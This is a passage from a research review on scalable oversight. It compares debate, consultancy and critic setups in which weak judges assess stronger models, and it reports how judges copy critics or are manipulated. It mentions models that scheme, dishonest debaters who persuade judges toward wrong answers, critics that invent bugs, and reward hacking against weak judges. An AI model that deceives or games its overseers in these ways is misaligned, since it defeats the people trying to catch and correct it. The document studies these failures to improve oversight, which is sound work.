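In this example, the assessor could read each paper correctly and still be far too confident. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are harder to spot because they come from training data and internal parameters that the agents that wrote the papers may share, or from biases that the human reviewers may share. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. An assessor could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then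 have to trust the agent's choice.

They also expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to notice than those in human-written research. Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. Other errors may be too strange for reviewers to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

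Other authors give partial support. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that his team at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its work on helping people supervise AI focused on them for much of 2025. He is still optimistic because he expects people will be able to read and understand the work of an AI researcher at roughly human level. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* traces much of current models' misbehavior to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If so, poor judgment helps create the behavior that overseers later have to catch. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, limits the worry to part of the field, because much empirical alignment research looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

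The argument is weaker as an explanation of why overseers miss bad behavior today. Bowkis and colleagues write about assessments of whole systems more capable than people, and they grant that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Also, evidence that is easy to collect may not be decisive, even if it includes ten thousand transcripts, when the model had no reason to misbehave in the situations they record.

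Some of what looks like a shortage of judgment may therefore be a shortage of good evidence. Bowkis and colleagues observe that the problem of combining results would disappear if a single experiment could settle whether an agent is scheming. Their aether example also fits this reading, since they say physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. The experiment was new evidence, but special relativity was a new explanation, and devising one is neither finding evidence nor judging it in the usual sense.

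### The case that two is the wrong number

An auditor may have the right evidence and read it correctly but still not think of what would explain it. Sheshadri and colleagues report a similar problem with their investigator agents, which found it easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. If forming a hypothesis is a separate step, the catch rate depends on three success rates instead of two. An overseer that succeeds 80% of the time at finding the evidence, 80% at explaining it and 80% at judging the explanation catches only about half of all cases (0.8³ = 0.51). An experimenter who recognized only finding and judging would have to attribute failures of explanation to one of those two skills.

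The ten papers give a similar reason to treat combining evidence as a separate step. Combining evidence is part of judgment as defined earlier, which covers a whole body of evidence, but a person could be good at reading single results and bad at seeing how they depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing AI agents on predictions about correlated events, which would measure this second ability more directly.

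However, almost any activity can be divided into smaller steps, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. An extra step is worth counting if an overseer can be bad at it while being good at the others, or if some remedy improves it without affecting the others. For example, giving an auditor a list of possible explanations might help it form hypotheses without improving its questions or its reading of the answers. If no such remedy exists, the extra step only describes judgment in more detail.

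A different objection is that finding and judging are too entangled to separate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red teaming, in which one model tries to provoke another into bad behavior, involves many judgment calls even though it looks like a well-defined search. The searching model has to choose which behaviors to look for, build a situation, interpret what happens and decide how to present it. Poor judgment therefore tends to produce poor questions, but that doesn't show that finding and judging are the same skill. A doctor's choice of tests depends on how they read earlier results, but one doctor can still be better at choosing tests and another at reading scans.

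The most radical view is that a single general ability underlies finding, explaining and judging evidence, so a more capable model is better at all three. None of these authors argues for this outright. Sheshadri and colleagues come closest, in a passing remark. Their investigator did much better when another model wrote varied prompts for its tools, and they suggest that such help may matter less as agents become more capable. Gu and colleagues found that better evidence detection went with more correct answers, which also fits this view but has other explanations.

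Even if finding and judging evidence depend on the same underlying ability, one of them can still limit an overseer. A model might be able to recognize sabotage in a transcript long before it can invent a situation that provokes it. Better scenarios would then help more than a better judge. In the long term, though, a stronger general model would make up for a weakness in either skill. Li and colleagues' small investigator suggests that training can also improve one skill by itself, but they did not test whether the investigator had also become a better judge.

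### Where the views make different predictions

These arguments leave several factual questions open, including why debate helps when it does. If finding evidence is the scarcer skill, most of the benefit should come from the facts the debaters bring out, and a judge given the same facts without the arguments should do nearly as well. If judging evidence is scarcer, it matters more whether debate helps a judge who could see all the evidence from the start, since any improvement would have to come from using that evidence better.

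A related question is what makes a judge use the evidence it is given. A judge that nearly always changes its verdict when shown a decisive passage mostly needs more such passages. If its verdict depends heavily on how the passage is presented or how confident the other side sounds, more evidence will help less than people who emphasize finding evidence would expect.

Asking good questions is partly a separate skill from judging evidence. If a weak overseer catches many more problems when a stronger model asks the questions and the overseer still judges the answers, its own questions were limiting it. Reviews of failed audits would give more detail if the reviewers recorded whether the decisive evidence never appeared, appeared but was misread, or appeared but nobody thought of the right explanation.

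The views differ most on what happens as search gets stronger. If checking a shown example is easy, stronger search should catch more bad outputs. But if judges are unreliable, stronger search could make their verdicts worse, because a strong enough search will also find harmless outputs that look bad to the judge, and a target model trained against that judge may learn to produce bad outputs that look harmless.

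Finally, the two skills may improve at different rates. If both depend on a single ability, they should improve together from one generation of models to the next. If one improves faster, the skill that limits overseers will change, and an oversight team that keeps spending its budget on the same skill could be funding the wrong one within a year.

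## Does debate help by supplying evidence or by improving judgment?

Debate experiments differ in whether the judge can see the source material. If debate helps much less when the judge can read all of it, then much of the benefit in the other experiments came from supplying evidence.

### Debaters who reveal pixels

In 2018, Irving and colleagues had no debaters more capable than people, so they let the debaters see something the judge could not. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more", and many later experiments used the same approach.

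In one debate experiment, two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only a few of its bright pixels. When those pixels were chosen at random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% of the time with four. In the debates, one debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels until the judge had six (or four). A game-playing program chose both debaters' moves by searching for the pixels most likely to sway the judge. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick misleading pixels.

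In one version, the dishonest player didn't have to commit to a wrong digit and won if the judge guessed wrong. The judge was still right on 74.4% of pictures when shown six pixels and 59.7% when shown four. In the other version, both players named their digit at the start and the judge only had to choose between the two. Accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

The judge was the same network throughout, so it can't have become better at reading pixels. When the players didn't commit to digits in advance, the judge answered the same question from the same number of pixels as before. Its gain therefore came from better-chosen evidence, even though an opponent chose half of it. Having the players name their digits first helped further by giving the judge an easier question. Some of the remaining errors probably came from missing evidence. The dishonest player did especially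 well at passing off a 5 as an 8. An honest player could have refuted this by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules allowed only bright pixels.

Irving and colleagues also built a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. An honest player can state a pixel's color without revealing it. If the claim were false, the opponent could reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who leaves it hidden in effect admits that the claim is true. The judge can therefore learn from a claim that nobody has backed with evidence, as long as someone was able and motivated to disprove it if it were false.

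### Stories the judge can skim

Later researchers used text instead of pixels. Many chose QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, including many science fiction stories. Most people who have only skimmed the text get the harder questions wrong.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong answer to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. They answered with the story alone, with the story and the quotations for both answers, or with the story, the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most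 accurate with the quotations but no arguments.

One possible reason was that the two writers had never replied to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. The 16 judges, chosen because they had done well in a pilot, had the story, the original quotations and up to five minutes per judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

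The experiment with online workers is unusual because it separated choosing evidence from arguing about it. A quotation picked by someone who had read the whole story helped a hurried reader, but an explanation of what the quotation meant did not. This may not be because the arguments used up reading time, since half of the workers who saw arguments finished within 57 seconds.

### Stories the judge cannot see

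Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, except for short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Most of their participants came from New York University's debate team. The judges started with almost no information, and in 91% of debates their first estimate was within five points of 50%. Their final answers were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, where they heard from only one expert.

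Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again with QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts, and the researchers used the one that another copy, standing in for the judge, rated most persuasive.

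| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The last human figure is an estimate from earlier work on QuALITY. If it is roughly right, people who read a 900-word debate did nearly as well as people who read the story. The language model judge closed only about 60% of the gap.

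Khan and colleagues also measured how much the quotations contributed by giving the language model judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word. The judge was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave that debater more ways to persuade. Parrish and colleagues had found something similar with human judges who could see the story. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their own human judges, 81% of those who answered also said they relied mainly on quotations.

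Kenton and colleagues (2024) noted that quote verification seemed to help the judge more than the arguments did, and that people overseeing a superhuman system may have no such tool. Khan and colleagues themselves expect useful debates to need verifiable evidence, such as trusted sources or experimental data.

However, more evidence doesn't fully explain why debate helped. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), yet judges did worse with consultants. One reason is selective quotation. Judges failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. Michael and colleagues suggest another reason, which resembles the unrevealed pixel in the cat-or-dog game. A debater's claim is more believable if a well-informed opponent hasn't disputed it, so debaters can assert more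 without proving it. If so, debate also made judges better at interpreting what they were told.

When judges still got a debate wrong, the cause was more often a debater's poor use of evidence than the judge's own error. Khan and colleagues found that the debater with the correct answer had used evidence badly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, usually by choosing poor quotations. The judge had missed or misread something in 25%. Michael and colleagues' figures were closer together, at 46% for poor use of evidence and 38% for judges who overlooked a clear argument. A single debate could count towards both figures.

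### When nothing is hidden

Khan and colleagues also tried debate on ordinary test questions, with no hidden text. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, and on nine of them it did worse than when it answered alone. They then had GPT-4 debate in front of Claude 2, a weaker model, and Claude 2 did no better than it did alone. They suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. A simpler problem is that a judge with all the information can ignore the debate and rely on its own opinion.

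Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations in one study. They used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the debaters had no extra material.

When the article was hidden, all but the weakest of the four judges, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with no help. But all four did best when they received the article without a debate. In these tasks, debate was a way of giving the judge part of the article, and it left out some of the useful information.

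On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from debate. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, both did worse with debate than without it. Debate also had no clear effect on the one task that combined text with images. It gave at most a small benefit to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which Kenton and colleagues consider the most informative judges because both were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them.

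They also read 24 debates from these tasks in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the exact flaw in the other side's reasoning, but the judge didn't use it. The other twelve were about questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and half of those errors came from ambiguous wording that the dishonest debater had exploited. The sample is small, but when the judge had all the material, more of the errors were errors of judgment than in the hidden-story debates, where the usual problem was a badly chosen quotation.

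### How the baseline changes the answer

Whether debate works depends heavily on what it is compared with. If the story is hidden from the judge, debate has a built-in advantage over a judge who answers alone, because almost any honest information about the story would help. Answering alone is a much harder baseline to beat when the judge can read the whole story.

Assigned consultancy, where the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, is a weak baseline for another reason. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that beating it shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. In Kenton and colleagues' study, debate beat assigned consultancy even on the tasks where debate barely improved on direct answering. A reader who saw only that comparison would conclude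 that debate helps whether or not the source is hidden.

Comparing debate with double consultancy is a fairer test of what the debating itself adds. In double consultancy, the judge sees a case for each answer, but the two consultants write separately and never respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) made this comparison on QuALITY questions.

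| Procedure | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by 9 points on both kinds of question. Just hearing a case for each answer accounted for 8.7 of those points on the easy questions and 5.3 on the hard ones, so on the hard questions something about the exchange may have helped beyond hearing both sides. The length of the exchange probably wasn't the cause, because judges in the same paper were as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three, and Khan and colleagues' language model judges did best after one or two rounds. Replies and replies to replies are central to the original theory of debate, but they helped judges little in these experiments, possibly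 because the questions were too easy to need them.

Debate looks worse again when it is compared with open consultancy, in which a single model chooses which answer to defend. A capable model usually chooses the right answer, so a judge who believes it will usually be right. Kenton and colleagues found that when the article was hidden from judges, they were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate, where one debater picks an answer and the other must oppose it. When nothing was hidden, accuracy was about equal. But judges usually accepted the consultant's answer when it was wrong, and they caught far more wrong choices in open debate. An overseer who wants to catch a misbehaving model should care most about these wrong choices, even though they hardly affect average accuracy while models are usually right.

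Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this to its extreme with a procedure they call OpenTrust, where the model answers and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be over 90% accurate without overseeing anything. They therefore propose a different measure, the agent score difference:

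ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability it assigns to the false answer after a model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge assigns the same probability to the answer being argued for, whether that answer is true or false.

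The researchers tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as judge and several stronger models as debaters. Some debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate scored highest, while consultancy scored below the judge working without help. The researchers suspect that talking with the consultant left the judge open to manipulation. The judge could see each problem in full, so debate can beat direct answering even when no source text is hidden from the judge. But the calculator gave some debaters results that the judge would have had to work out for itself, and the experiment was only meant as a demonstration.

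### Newer debates without a hidden source

Experiments in 2026 have mostly stopped using hidden stories. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two more specific statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

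This is the best evidence so far that debate can help people when no source is hidden, but it doesn't show that their judgment improved. The judges were not experts, and the Opus 4.5 debaters could supply many facts from memory that the judges didn't know. Part of the gain may have required little judgment. The group's accuracy began below 50%, so people who merely lost confidence in a false belief and guessed would have raised it by almost nine points.

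The AI judges in the study probably had more of the facts already than the human judges did. When the researchers didn't give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In most other settings, the AI judges gained much less than people did, or nothing.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the adversarial format is itself a problem for weak judges. They instead have two models that gave different answers work together to find out which is right. In each round, the models look for the particular premise or step they disagree about, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop if they agree, and the judge reads the exchange and decides. On three sets of expert-level questions,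 including GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. The comparison covers questions on which the models first disagree and one of them is right, so picking between the two answers at random would score 50%. On average, then, debate gave these judges no useful help, even though nothing was hidden from them.

The better result may not come from better judging either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two models agree on the right answer 45% of the time, agree on the wrong one 20% of the time, and stay divided the other 35%. A judge who accepts every agreed answer and otherwise flips a coin would be right 0.45 + 0.35/2, or 62.5%, of the time without understanding any of the arguments. Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that when the models usually reach agreement, accuracy depends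 mostly on the models and hardly at all on the judge. They also assume that both models are honest, so the method shifts the work of judging from the overseer to the models being overseen.

A training experiment at Google DeepMind is more encouraging for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The judge saw only the problem and the proposed solution in one version, and in the other it also saw a short critique arguing that the solution was wrong. With critiques, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without them and 77.3% when the correct answers served as the reward. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer during training, which the researchers consider more important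 than the two-point gain.

In this experiment, as in the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, the judge could see the whole problem and the whole solution. Even so, debate may help by finding evidence, because a critic can point to a faulty line that the judge might never have looked at closely. Any gain in these experiments is therefore an upper limit on how much debate improves judgment.

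### What differs besides the hidden text

Debate gives large and fairly consistent gains when capable debaters can quote from a source that the judge can't see, and small or inconsistent gains when the judge can see everything. This suggests that much of its benefit comes from delivering evidence, and tests with and without quotations support that explanation. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which did not involve debate, also supports it. In that study, language models looked for errors in written answers, sometimes with the source text and sometimes without. A stronger judge did not make up for the missing source, as a leading model without it scored 0.119 lower than a mid-range model that had it. Judges without the source also marked 73 to 80% of the text of error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25 to 57% for judges that had it.

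The comparison is weak mainly because the hidden-source and visible-source experiments also differ in their tasks, models and judges. Most of the large gains come from questions about fiction, which a quoted passage can settle, while most of the disappointing results come from mathematics, logic and science, where there may be nothing to quote. Judges also have less room to improve when nothing is hidden. Those who can't see the story start near 50%, but GPT-4 already scored over 70% on the ordinary test questions that Khan and colleagues first tried.

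The debaters also differ. Khan and colleagues found that on very hard science questions their debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive case, so debate may have failed there because neither side had anything useful to say. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study used the same science questions both with no extra material and with an expert's explanation of the correct answer, given only to the debaters. The explanation makes the debaters better informed and also gives them information the judge lacks, so a larger gain with it could come from either change.

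Another problem is that many of the weak results with visible source material come from language-model judges. People have usually judged debates better than models have, and in Carro and colleagues' study debate helped them even though no source was hidden. However, the judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments were also people, and arguments did not help them.

Adding one condition to Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study would make a cleaner test. On the hidden-article tasks, the same judges answered with no help, with a debate, and with the article, but never with the article and the debate together. If they were more accurate with both than with the article alone, the debate would have to be helping them use evidence they already had. Parrish and colleagues made nearly this comparison with human readers and found no benefit, but their readers had only a few minutes with each story, and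 the arguments came from hired writers in 2022 rather than a current model.

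## What makes a weak judge use the evidence it is given

Debate helped little, on average, when judges could already see everything, but its effect varied widely between judges. Elasky and colleagues used the same procedure with five pairings of debaters and judges. Three of the judges improved a lot and two did not improve at all, and the transcripts suggest why.

### One procedure, five judges

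In the proposer-critic debates, the proposer and the critic are copies of one strong model, and a weaker model judges the proposer's solution. The main comparison is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems with hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

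Accuracy would be misleading here because most of the solutions were right. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores (each from 0 to 1), one for identifying right solutions and one for wrong ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43.

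| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |

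The last two results could easily be due to chance, and the samples were large enough that a true gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely.

Where debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge approved roughly 60% of these after consultancy and a third after debate. Across the three pairings where debate helped, approvals of wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts, while rejections of right ones changed by less than 3 points. If developers use such verdicts as a training reward, approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

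Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. On the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and that message reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, this shorter version cost an estimated $21, compared with $58 for the full debate. More advocacy helped much less. When a second consultant also solved the problem and defended its own answer, the Qwen judge's score rose only from 0.695 to 0.717, compared with 0.833 after debate.

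### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. One is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is from the solution alone. The critic was clearly better in the three pairings where debate helped. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was better by only 0.7 points.

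Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including in the two pairings where debate failed, so this advantage did not predict where debate would help. A critic that checks well adds little if the judge checks equally well.

A further test of this used the same debates from the larger Qwen model and changed only the judge or its instructions. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to work through a test case of its own. The simpler version left out both directions.

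| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The debate scores hardly change, but the consultancy scores rise, so the gain shrinks. A judge that can find the flaws itself needs a critic less. The table also shows that about half of the original 14-point gain came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse without a critic, and Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points more reliable. They did not rerun the puzzle pairings, whose gains may be inflated in the same way.

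The warnings may have backfired because a judge told to find its own counterexample sometimes invents one. In one debate, both debaters correctly said a program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming one line would overwrite the end of a list, although the line before it made that impossible.

### A judge that checks

The judge must also treat the critic's message as a claim to check, not as testimony to summarize. One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that were too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that there was a minimum total. The judge worked out that the minimum for three nodes is 5, tried a smaller total that neither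 debater had tried, and saw that the program would accept it.

The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection very differently. The program was three lines long and printed 4 when the input was 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but got the program's output wrong. The judge claimed in a table that the program had a special case for 0, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence. The critic's input was decisive evidence, and the judge could have confirmed the failure by reading the three lines of code.

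To find out how common each pattern was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code or working out the puzzle's rule. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such checking.

| Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
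|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less when a critic was present. They seem to have relied on the critic instead of checking for themselves, and the critic was no more accurate than they were, which would explain why their scores barely moved.

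Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition is enough alone. A stronger test would pair a careless judge with an excellent critic, and a careful judge with a mediocre one. The checking rates come from a single AI reviewer whose labels no human checked, and they leave out wrong verdicts.

Checking can also fail when the judge lets the proposer decide what to check. On the puzzles, judges who approved a wrong solution had almost always accepted the proposer's rule and gone through the proposer's own examples, without testing the rule against the final grid. The checks they did could not have exposed the error.

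### Mathematics tasks and two objections

In June 2026 the team added more than 700 competition mathematics problems. Debate beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing (0.690 to 0.535) and for gpt-oss (0.746 to 0.682). The smaller Qwen pairing again showed no clear gain. Because gpt-oss benefited on mathematics but not on code, a developer can't assume that a pairing's result on one kind of task holds for another.

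Debate's benefit on mathematics looks smaller when compared with a judge that reads only the solution. That judge scored 0.750 with gpt-oss and 0.625 with the smaller Qwen pairing, compared with 0.746 and 0.575 after debate. With the larger Qwen pairing it scored 0.641, about 5 points below debate, whereas a judge given a one-sided defense was about 15 points below. Much of debate's apparent benefit came from avoiding the harm done by a one-sided defense.

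A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 could favor debate. Judges approve more solutions after consultancy than after debate, and macro-F1 penalizes lopsided verdicts even when they are no less informative. For example, if half of the solutions are right, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 when it approves half of them but about 0.40 when it approves 90%.

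The team answered by calculating what random judges would score if they approved solutions as often as the real ones did. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the random judges scored 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so lopsidedness accounts for about 1 point of the 14. The team also used Youden's J, which equals *D* − *f* in the earlier formula for the catch rate and is zero for any judge that guesses. On this measure, debate kept its advantage in all three original successful pairings and in the two that gained on mathematics. This answers the objection about the metric, but consultancy is still sometimes a weak baseline.

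The same researcher objected that the procedure is not really adversarial. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both do well if the solution is right, so the critic is more like an extra grader than an opponent. The team accepted this and said they want to test both cooperative and competitive versions in training. Until they do, the results apply to critics that try to help and sometimes make mistakes. An overseer worried about deception also needs to know what happens when the critic tries to mislead the judge.

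### Checking or copying?

The paper found that successful judges checked the critic's claims in nearly every correct verdict. In the June update, however, the team wrote that judges were probably just rubber-stamping the critic, so that much of debate's benefit came from the critic being better at spotting errors.

Their evidence is that judges did worse when the critic was wrong. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the smaller Qwen pairing.

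Part of the conflict disappears because the checking rates cover only correct verdicts. When a judge follows a mistaken critic, its verdict is wrong, so the case is excluded from the sample. A judge could therefore check carefully in 98% of its correct verdicts and still copy the critic in many of its wrong ones.

The drop in recall also exaggerates how much judges copy, because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would probably have done badly alone. The team has verdicts from the same judges on the same solutions without a critic, so it could compare recall on the problems where the critic was wrong, but it has not reported this.

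"Rubber-stamping" overstates how much these judges deferred to the critic. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. These judges overruled a mistaken critic about half the time and a correct one much less often, so they must have had some information of their own. Still, on the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's message scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they added little to the critic's verdicts. Adding a critic of this kind probably won't give an overseer a judge that is much better than the critic.

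### People checking an AI's answer

Critics can also mislead by inventing flaws. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics wrongly rejected a correct solution in 3.0 to 10.7% of the programming debates, but in less than 2% of the puzzle debates. They think it is easier to make a false account of what a program does sound plausible than a false rule for a puzzle with several worked examples.

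OpenAI ran into this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that helps people find bugs in code. McAleese and colleagues found that critic models that reported more real bugs also invented more bugs. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that people working with it did no better than it did alone. A human reviewer could in principle have put the team ahead by keeping the real bugs and throwing out the invented ones.

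People may also go wrong because they already expect the AI to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of this, using difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right three times out of four, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

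In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the model gave. Half of them had first read arguments from the model for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a reliable overall benefit. But the arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs repeating, but it matches what Kenton and colleagues saw with AI judges in 2024.

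The second study gave people much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who did the task without any AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study.

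After their research, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), includes participants' explanations. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

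This reasoning is partly sound. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction in 30% of the cases where it is wrong and never where it is right. Someone who finds no contradiction should then raise their confidence from 75% to about 81%, and someone who finds one should drop it to zero. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to about 57%, but in the study it rose. Participants may have missed contradictions that their searches turned up, made too much of not finding any, or trusted the AI too little before they began.

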